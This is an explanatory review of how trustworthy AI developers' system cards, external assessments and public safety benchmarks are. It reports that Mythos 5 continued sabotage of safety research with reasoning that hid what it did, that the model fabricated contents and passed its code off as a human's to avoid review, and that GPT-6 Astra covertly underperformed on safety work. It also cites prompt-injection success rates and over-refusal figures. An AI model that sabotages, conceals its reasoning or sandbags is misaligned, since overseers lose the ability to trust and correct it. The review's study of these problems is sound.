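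Two other reviews looked at what model cards cover. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on Hugging Face. All but two had a card, and 75.2% of the models had some safety content. But Chae and colleagues counted safety content by keyword, so one vague warning about harmful output is enough for a card to count. They found terms connected with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers for 256 models, which seems high, and some of those matches may have nothing to do with safety.

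A model's popularity was almost unrelated to how thorough its card was. The developer mattered much more. Meta and Google used many safety terms in their cards, while Alibaba used few in the cards for its Qwen models.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, graded 100 Hugging Face model cards by depth. More than 90% described the model's architecture, and about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. They also had three AI models find and score the public documentation of 50 models, including some from leading companies. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. These scores measure only how complete the documents are, but the gap suggests that findings about ordinary Hugging Face cards don't apply to the long system cards of the largest developers.

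### Social impacts

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers published at release with 183 later sources, most of them from third parties. They scored how well each source covered seven topics: bias, harmful content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of data workers and moderators. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and its coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously. The final version of the paper has 248 third-party sources and the same conclusions.

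The study's design also favors outsiders here. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for each topic, so a paper on bias was included because it was about bias. A release report has to cover everything about a model, so it will usually look thin next to a paper on a single subject. The design is less likely to explain the decline over time, because that comparison involves only developers. The study left out tests for weapons and cyberattacks, so this finding doesn't cover them.

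Only the developer can supply some of the missing information, such as who moderated the content. In interviews, developers said they give such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures help a product win customers or a regulator demands them.

### Do the scores hold up?

Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, checked published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. It compared the published score with its own result for eight models, each from a different developer and released between 2023 and 2025.

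| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
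| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare. But with standard errors this large, it could not have detected gaps smaller than about four to six points. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers published themselves, six are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference is 1.1 points. The margin of error on that average is about two points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If developers get a small boost from choosing favourable settings, it is probably no more than about three points on this test.

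GPQA is close to the best case for honest reporting because its questions are public, each has one right answer, and anyone with an account can put them to a released model. A developer that inflated its score should expect someone to notice. Developers are much less likely to be caught inflating the results of most safety tests. In its main behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic gave AI investigators about 1,450 scenarios and had another Claude model judge the results. Some scenarios included Anthropic's internal code and real sessions from its own staff, so no outsider could run the same audit.

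The closest thing to a re-run of Anthropic's audit is a smaller test using Petri, a public tool that the nonprofit Meridian Labs now maintains. Meridian and UK AISI tested models from several companies on 173 scenarios, with judges from three developers. Mythos 5 tied with other recent Claude models for the best results on nearly every measure. This supports Anthropic's claim to be ahead of its competitors, though the scenarios were simpler than those in its own audit and Anthropic created the tool.

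Even ordinary benchmarks are getting harder for outsiders to re-run. Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, blocks some requests that its safety filters flag. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, explains in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* that outside testers could count a blocked question as a failure or retry it on the weaker Opus 4.8, which meant testing a mixture of two models. Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 publicly, so they could not test it.

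### The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A developer can report every number correctly and still give a misleading impression. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accuses Anthropic of doing this in the card it published in June 2026. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its strongest criticism is that Anthropic reported declines in safety quietly, under a reassuring headline. The card supports this criticism in some places but not in others.

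Simula reports that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The figure comes from tests by AISI, whose results Anthropic published in the card. AISI had the model work as a research agent on AI safety tasks, and it never compromised the research when it started from scratch. When AISI gave it transcripts in which sabotage was already under way, Mythos 5 continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for the earlier Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

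So "seven times" is right for the comparison with Mythos Preview, but only when the model is continuing sabotage that someone else started. Simula's summary leaves that condition out, which is the same kind of fault Simula finds in Anthropic. AISI called the increase noteworthy but was unsure what it meant for real use, and worried that small misdeeds could escalate in the same way. When the sabotage transcript included reasoning and Mythos 5 continued the sabotage, its reasoning didn't match its output 69% of the time, which suggests it was hiding what it did.

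Simula has a point about how Anthropic presented this result. In the executive summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and doesn't mention the difference between 14% and 1%. Anthropic does mention the tendency in a list of key findings around page 100, but adds that it does not find it "fully novel or actively dangerous". AISI's figures come 30 pages later. In the launch post, Anthropic called the level of misaligned behaviour low and similar to Opus 4.8's, based on its own audit.

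Simula also writes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards are worse at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. The results in the card are more mixed:

| Successful attacks | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks, chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Coding, adaptive attacker, with safeguards | 0.41% | 0.0% | 2.09% |
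| Computer use, adaptive attacker, with safeguards | 0.46% | 0.32% | 5.11% |
| Web browsing, no safeguards | 29.7% | 5.9% | 31.5% |
| Web browsing, safeguards in use at launch | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Web browsing, updated safeguards | 0% | 0% | 0.08% |

Mythos 5 did best on the fixed set of attacks. It did worse than Mythos Preview on every other test, except that the two tied at zero successful attacks with the updated safeguards. It usually did better than Opus 4.8, but in web browsing with the safeguards then in use, attacks succeeded 13 times as often on Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was planning to deploy the updated safeguards.

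In the executive summary, Anthropic highlights the result on the fixed attacks as the best yet on that benchmark and leaves out the browsing result. But in the body of the card, it warns that fixed sets of attacks can give "a false sense of security" and notes that its models have been near the top of this benchmark for several releases. Anthropic also calls Fable 5 its most robust generally available model, but that claim is inconsistent with its own browsing results for the safeguards in use at the time.

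The criticism applies least to the self-harm results. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, without the instructions that Anthropic adds on its website, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54% of the time and Mythos Preview 70%. The margins of error are about 14 points, so the scores alone don't prove a decline, but Anthropic's policy experts also judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker. Anthropic acknowledges "some regressions" in this area in the executive summary. With the website's instructions, Fable 5 scored 96%, compared with 85% for Opus 4.8.

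Simula also raised a serious concern about a safeguard that made Fable 5 perform worse on advanced tasks without notifying the user. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, the policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile", and Anthropic quickly changed the safeguard. The model now refuses the request or passes it to a less capable model, and notifies the user in either case. Anthropic rewrote the relevant parts of the card two days after publication and listed the changes at the front, so anyone who cites the card should give the date of the version they read.

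Simula found similar declines in OpenAI's documents on GPT-5.5. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI or Google about comparisons with rivals and about contaminated test data. Simula's critique is not fully independent of the audits above, because Michael Riegler, who led it, is also an author of *Evaluation Cards* and of the social-impact study.

### Mistakes and corrections

Some errors in system cards are ordinary slips. Anthropic corrected its card for Mythos Preview one day after the date on the cover. It removed a quotation from Opus 4.6 that it had attributed to the new model. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation, because it had not used the latest version of their report.

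Anthropic corrected the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card twice. It had put the wrong model's name on some figures and described a change to one benchmark's grading that didn't apply to the published runs. For 16 days, the executive summary also rated alignment risk as "low" when the detailed section rated it "very low". It is hard to rely much on the difference between two such labels if the developer can mix them up in its own summary. These corrections are public only because Anthropic keeps a list of changes, so a developer that edits its documents silently would look more accurate.

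### Findings against the developer's interest

Developers also publish results that make them look bad. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 refused about 90% of malicious requests in a coding test, while its two predecessors refused about 95%. Using tools that read the model's internal state, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes makes up the contents of a missing file or message and appears to represent them internally as made up. Anthropic also described a case in which the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

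In November 2026, OpenAI similarly published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that OpenAI's own monitoring had mostly missed it. Outsiders would have struggled to find this out themselves.

A finding like this is more believable than a good score, because the developer had a reason to leave it out. Some admissions help the developer's case, however. Anthropic included the story about the second review in a list of ways Mythos 5 falls short of human researchers, and that list supports the company's conclusion that the model can't yet automate AI research. Embarrassing findings also show only that a developer is willing to publish some bad news, not how many other such findings it has kept to itself.

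### Cards that AI models help to write

AI models already do part of the work behind a system card. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a section in which Claude reviews the alignment assessment. A Claude model also scored how well Mythos 5 follows the principles Anthropic trains it on, and Anthropic acknowledges that a grader may favour a model whose reasoning resembles its own. It is harder to establish how much of the text in such cards AI models now draft.

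Outsiders' tools for documenting benchmarks show some of the ways developers' own reports could go wrong. When Reuel, Chim and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 sort 635 benchmarks into categories by name alone, it put JudgeBench, which tests how well models grade other models, under law, and LLM-Stats, which collects leaderboard scores, under mathematics. People reviewed the list and changed 17 entries. The program that generates their benchmark descriptions checks whether each statement is accurate but not whether something important is missing. A system card checked only for accuracy could likewise leave out the main problem.

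When an AI model drafts a card, errors are probably most likely to get through if the model writes fairly well. Staff will check a bad draft line by line, and an excellent one needs little checking, but people under deadline pressure may approve a draft without checking it closely because it reads well. But AI models can read far more test transcripts and repeat more experiments than people can, so cards could become more thorough even as their authors read less of them.

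### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 2026. Chae and colleagues point out that it applies mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which leaves out most open-weight models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

Under SB 53, a developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can put these summaries in a system card. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

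SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers may not misstate whether they are following their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. RAISE imposes similar duties on developers above the same revenue threshold and also prohibits false or misleading statements. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

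These rules would not settle most of the disputes in this section. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A misleading account of how a model handles conversations about self-harm would normally fall outside that definition. AISI's sabotage test comes closer to meeting it, but Anthropic published the test's figures. A court would probably find it hard to rule that leaving them out of a two-page summary was a false statement.

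Neither law specifies which tests a developer must run or which settings it must report, so a card could comply with both and still omit the temperature and token limit. They also don't require an independent audit, which Illinois will require from 2028. But a developer now risks a penalty for a plainly false statement about catastrophic danger, which makes its statements on that subject somewhat more credible than its other safety claims.

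## What do outside assessors add, and how independent are they?

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The internal version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, the nonprofit evaluator, read the internal version and calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

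Anthropic's public sentence wasn't false, but it left out information that nobody could have discovered by running benchmarks. An assessor with access to internal information can compare what a company says publicly with what it says internally. But the company decides who gets that access, and the public has to trust the assessor.

### What each kind of access can check

Anyone with an account can test a released model through its public interface. These tests can check how the product behaves, how it compares with rivals and whether its safeguards stop known attacks. They are weak evidence that the model lacks a dangerous skill, because it can be hard for an outsider to tell whether a model is unable to answer or is refusing.

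Early access lets an assessor test the model while the developer can still change it or delay the release. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory experiments. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that testers of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Testers need both, because the model may change after an early checkpoint, while the final candidate usually leaves little time to act on findings.

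To check a claim about what a model could do if misused, an assessor needs a version with fewer safeguards. If that version fails at a weapons task after the assessor has tried hard to get it to succeed, the failure gives real support to the developer's claim that the model can't help. The assessor still needs the ordinary version to judge the safeguards.

Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, help an assessor interpret a score. They can contain signs that the model failed on purpose, cheated, or behaved well because it recognised a test. But they aren't a complete record of what drives the model. When Claude Mythos 5 continued sabotage in UK AISI's tests, its reasoning often didn't match its output.

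Internal documents let an assessor check claims about the company as well as the model, such as how much of its internal AI use the company monitors. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic pilot risk report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. With this access, an assessor can judge whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, but it is much harder to tell whether the evidence is complete, because the company chose most of it.

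An assessor with staff-like access, who works in the office, searches internal tools and talks to researchers, may find a problem that nobody thought to mention. This access also makes it possible to check negative claims, such as the claim that there have been no serious incidents other than those in the report.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many of these risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone can't cover. Apollo gives the example of OpenAI's AI agents breaching the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2026, which happened much earlier in development than the final checkpoint. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator,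 so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

Outside assessors may get more access of one kind without getting another. In its autumn 2026 study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR saw internal training data and scores for unreleased models. But Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received a chance to try those models itself. METR therefore had far more information about Anthropic's research than an ordinary outside tester, but it relied on Anthropic's own runs for the scores.

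### METR's review of the August risk report

METR's October 2026 review covered the part of the risk report on misalignment, where Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended aims was low. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, worked only from the internal version of the report. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and ran no tests of their own for it. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

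METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But it agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Its main reason was close to the first of the eight claims in Anthropic's case, that the models probably couldn't do serious harm without anyone noticing.

The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker with each stronger model. Anthropic's July models may have been safe because they weren't good enough at evading people, but we can't assume the same of their successors without new tests. An argument from good alignment or strong monitoring would last longer, but METR found that part of the case much less convincing.

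Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if there were one. A reassuring result is weaker evidence when the methods could miss high risk. For example, if a company's methods always give a reassuring result when risk is low, and also give one 80% of the time when risk is high, that result should reduce the odds of high risk by only a fifth. The 80% is hypothetical, since METR gave no such figure.

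The redactions in the public version of the risk report also made Anthropic's case look better than it was. They removed examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's earlier reviews follow a similar pattern. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR worried that the model's awareness of being tested had made the results less reliable. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

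METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers a different part of the company's February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

METR agreed with Anthropic about misalignment in two cases, relying partly on the model's limited capabilities in one and on weeks of uneventful public use in the other. A company deciding whether to start using a much more capable model internally would have neither kind of evidence.

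### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before October 15, 2026, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

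Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications, but it can still require redactions in categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) adds that METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Its evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

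OpenAI followed on November 16 with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. Each has its own scope:

| Assessor and host | What it will assess | Main limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Redactions in categories set in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Redactions of confidential information; extra conditions on what staff say in conversation |
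| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Redactions of confidential information; findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

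Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. They plan two public reports, but OpenAI can request a delay in publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms on which an outside assessor works. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment for the six-week pilot, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and will give them raw reasoning traces, a large number of past transcripts, and access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused.

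Transluce can't publish results on the internal-only model, even though the project is about how well OpenAI tests models before release. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss a serious problem in that model, the public won't see the result. But the unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

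*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can use what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumour, but it also gives OpenAI some control over a type of evidence that staff-like access is supposed to provide. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can publish that fact. Apollo can also publish how redactions affected its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

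OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz argues that the November arrangement falls short of that, and Transluce agrees that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. METR's part is closer to a real investigation. OpenAI chose the training run, but within it METR can set its own priorities, sample checkpoints and design experiments, subject to agreed limits on access and resources.

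### How independent are the assessors?

METR needs Anthropic's permission to do work like its study of research speed, and that is probably a bigger conflict of interest than payment. METR took no money from Anthropic for the study, though Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR used free tokens (model usage) from the company. METR doesn't need Anthropic's fees to survive, as it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

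In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no power that the company can't take away. As evidence of the closeness, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with ties that close to a client might have to step aside.

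METR's publications since Gyges wrote in September are some evidence against the first objection. A month later, METR published a review that harshly criticised Anthropic's argument, even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Social ties could still affect METR's work in ways that are hard to see, such as which questions it asks or how much benefit of the doubt it gives. METR is open about these ties, which helps readers judge its work but doesn't remove their possible influence.

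Gyges's other two objections are stronger. METR spent eleven weeks on the study of research speed, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. That is a large effort for outside AI testing, but small relative to the company being studied. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Banks can't dismiss those examiners, but no law obliges Anthropic to continue its arrangement with METR.

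Companies can also influence a result through their choice of assessor. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but an assessor chosen by a regulator wouldn't need the company's approval. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, differs from the other three assessors because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve training. Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like contracting. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may be useful for safety, but readers shouldn't count it as an audit.

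### The case for confidentiality, and its cost

METR published its study of research speed on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it, although the October announcement had described only narrow categories of redaction. METR had started the work in August, before that announcement. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

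Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The supporting analysis used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also relied on evidence that the public can't see, so readers can't judge how much that evidence should narrow the range.

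As the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests, readers learn little from knowing only that an assessor had excellent access. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Just Security, 2026), Aswad asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. METR acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

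Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Financial auditors can apply standards developed over decades, but AI safety experts are still working out what counts as good evidence, and they can't easily correct one another if the evidence is secret. This objection is stronger than the worry about METR's motives because it would apply even to a perfectly honest assessor.

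The companies have real reasons for secrecy. Anthropic says that some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It told METR that the November redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on similar grounds. Anyone worried that AI development is going too fast should take that defence seriously. Sharing secrets with more people also increases the chance of a leak. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

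But a reason like this can justify too many redactions, because almost any detail about how a company speeds up its research is useful to rivals and also embarrassing to the company if it has crossed a threshold. Outsiders can't tell which consideration decided a particular redaction. The case for withholding a training method is strong, but it is weaker for withholding whether a figure is "less than two" or "plausibly more than two", which would help readers much more than a competitor.

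Companies don't always redact this much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents inside those companies. METR found no important redactions beyond those it marked in the text. Details about misbehaving agents, the report's subject, are probably less valuable to rivals than details of how to do research faster.

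A second independent reader would help where the evidence has to stay secret. A government institute could examine the redacted material and say publicly whether it supports the assessor's conclusion. OpenAI's plan to send Transluce's full report to the Safety and Security Committee is a weaker check, because the committee belongs to the foundation's own board. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has suggested that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If METR could publish a test that others could run on public models, they could at least check its methods, though not its results on secret models.

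### Findings that appear only in the developer's card

Many outside test results reach the public only through the developer's account, which is not independent even if the test was. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outsiders' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", and in practice OpenAI decides what is relevant.

A developer's account of an outside test can leave out important details, such as which version of GPT-5.5 completed UK AISI's simulated attack, or get them wrong, as Anthropic's first summary of Eleos AI Research's findings did. But developers also publish unflattering results from outside assessors, such as UK AISI's sabotage figures for Mythos 5.

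An assessor's own publication is better evidence than a developer's summary because the assessor decides what to emphasise. Apollo Research publishes a list of its assessments for system cards, with what it tested and its key findings, so readers can compare its wording with the developer's. When the card is the only source, readers should look for the assessor's exact words, what access the assessor had, and whether it approved the text. Readers cannot tell from a card whether the developer left out a whole assessment.

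### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

An independent finding does little good if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, tries to measure whether companies act on such findings. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 1,120 separate findings about leading models.

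They then narrowed these to 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the criteria they had set in advance for significant risk. For each, they looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented it and credited it to the finding.

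Of the 179 findings, 154 (86.0%) had no such response. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% would include problems that a company fixed quietly, or fixed publicly without crediting the outside tester. So the share of findings that led to some change is probably higher than 14%, perhaps much higher. Companies sometimes have good reasons to keep quiet, for example because describing a new filter might help someone get around it. A general finding that a model is good at hacking may also have no single fix, especially if the developer had already planned safeguards for that risk.

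But the study does measure what the public can verify, which is nothing for most serious findings. A company that fixes a problem can usually say so without describing the fix in detail. Casper and colleagues compare AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal mechanisms for responding to findings and checking that problems have been fixed. OpenAI's November arrangements include ways to resolve disputes over access and publication, but Transluce's published terms don't require OpenAI to respond to what Transluce finds.

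### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for how much confidence an audit should give. It defines an audit as rigorous checking of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. Its four AI Assurance Levels differ in how much the auditor sees, how long the work lasts, and how far the auditor has to take the company's word.

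At the first level, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. This roughly matches the best outside testing when the paper came out. At the second level, the auditor examines more of the organisation, has more access and relies less on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a general baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third level is more demanding than the second. At the fourth, the auditor checks continuously, and the checks should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, which might be enough to support a treaty between rival countries.

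The scale is useful because "independently assessed" can describe very different things. METR's October review was near the bottom because it covered only one document, which Anthropic wrote, and was short. METR's embedded team should be able to do better. But no arrangement at either company is close to the fourth level, because the company still controls the laptops, grants the access and approves the redactions. An assessor working under these conditions could catch honest mistakes and careless exaggeration, but would find it much harder to catch a company that was determined to lie.

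An audit at any level also needs a claim to check. Cotra observes that companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that someone could clearly verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to confirm or refute them. In the OpenAI pilot, an early attempt at this, Apollo will examine four claims. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear case would refute this claim, but finding none supports it only to the extent that the monitoring would catch such cases. Another is that strong evaluations do not elicit subversion, and the result will depend on which evaluations everyone agrees to call strong.

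### What the law requires of outside assessment

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose to what extent they involved outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to involve any.

Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside tests only if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. In the second case, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk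 is acceptable.

Under the code, signatories also agree to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. This includes access to reasoning traces and the versions with the fewest safeguards, which ordinary customers lack. In their reports to the EU's AI Office, signatories must include any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality, or explain why no outside evaluator took part. Regulators should therefore depend less than the public on the developer's summary. But words such as "adequate" and "qualified" are open to wide interpretation, and the developer still picks the evaluator.

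Illinois will go further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. This answers part of Gyges's objection about revocable power, because a company can't avoid a required audit by withdrawing an invitation. The audits' value will depend on how the auditors define independence, how much they can see and what standard they judge the company against. If they check only whether a company followed its own safety framework, a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

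## Do public safety benchmarks measure safety?

A typical public safety benchmark measures how often a model refuses. The tester sends the model a fixed list of harmful requests, such as a request to write a phishing email to steal bank details. A judge, usually another language model, labels each response safe or unsafe. The model's score is the percentage labeled safe, and readers tend to assume that a model with a higher score is safer.

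Benchmarks score responses in very different ways. In HELM Safety, a set of five benchmarks from Stanford's HELM project, two language models rate each response on a five-point scale. Some older benchmarks only search the response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". This takes little compute, but it gives full credit to a model that apologises and then answers anyway.

Even if every response were judged correctly, the score wouldn't be enough, because a program that refused every request would get 100%. So researchers have also built over-refusal benchmarks, in which models lose points for refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on 375 such requests, most of them from a set chosen to be hard. The models refused 31% on average, and GPT-5.2 refused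 57%.

### Refusing more raises some scores and lowers others

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. For the 134 models with complete scores, the study used factor analysis to look for a few underlying traits that could explain why certain scores rise and fall together. If the benchmarks all measured one thing called safety, a single trait should explain most of the differences between models. But one trait explained only 47% of the differences, while three explained 77%.

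| Benchmark | Meant to test | Judge | Trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
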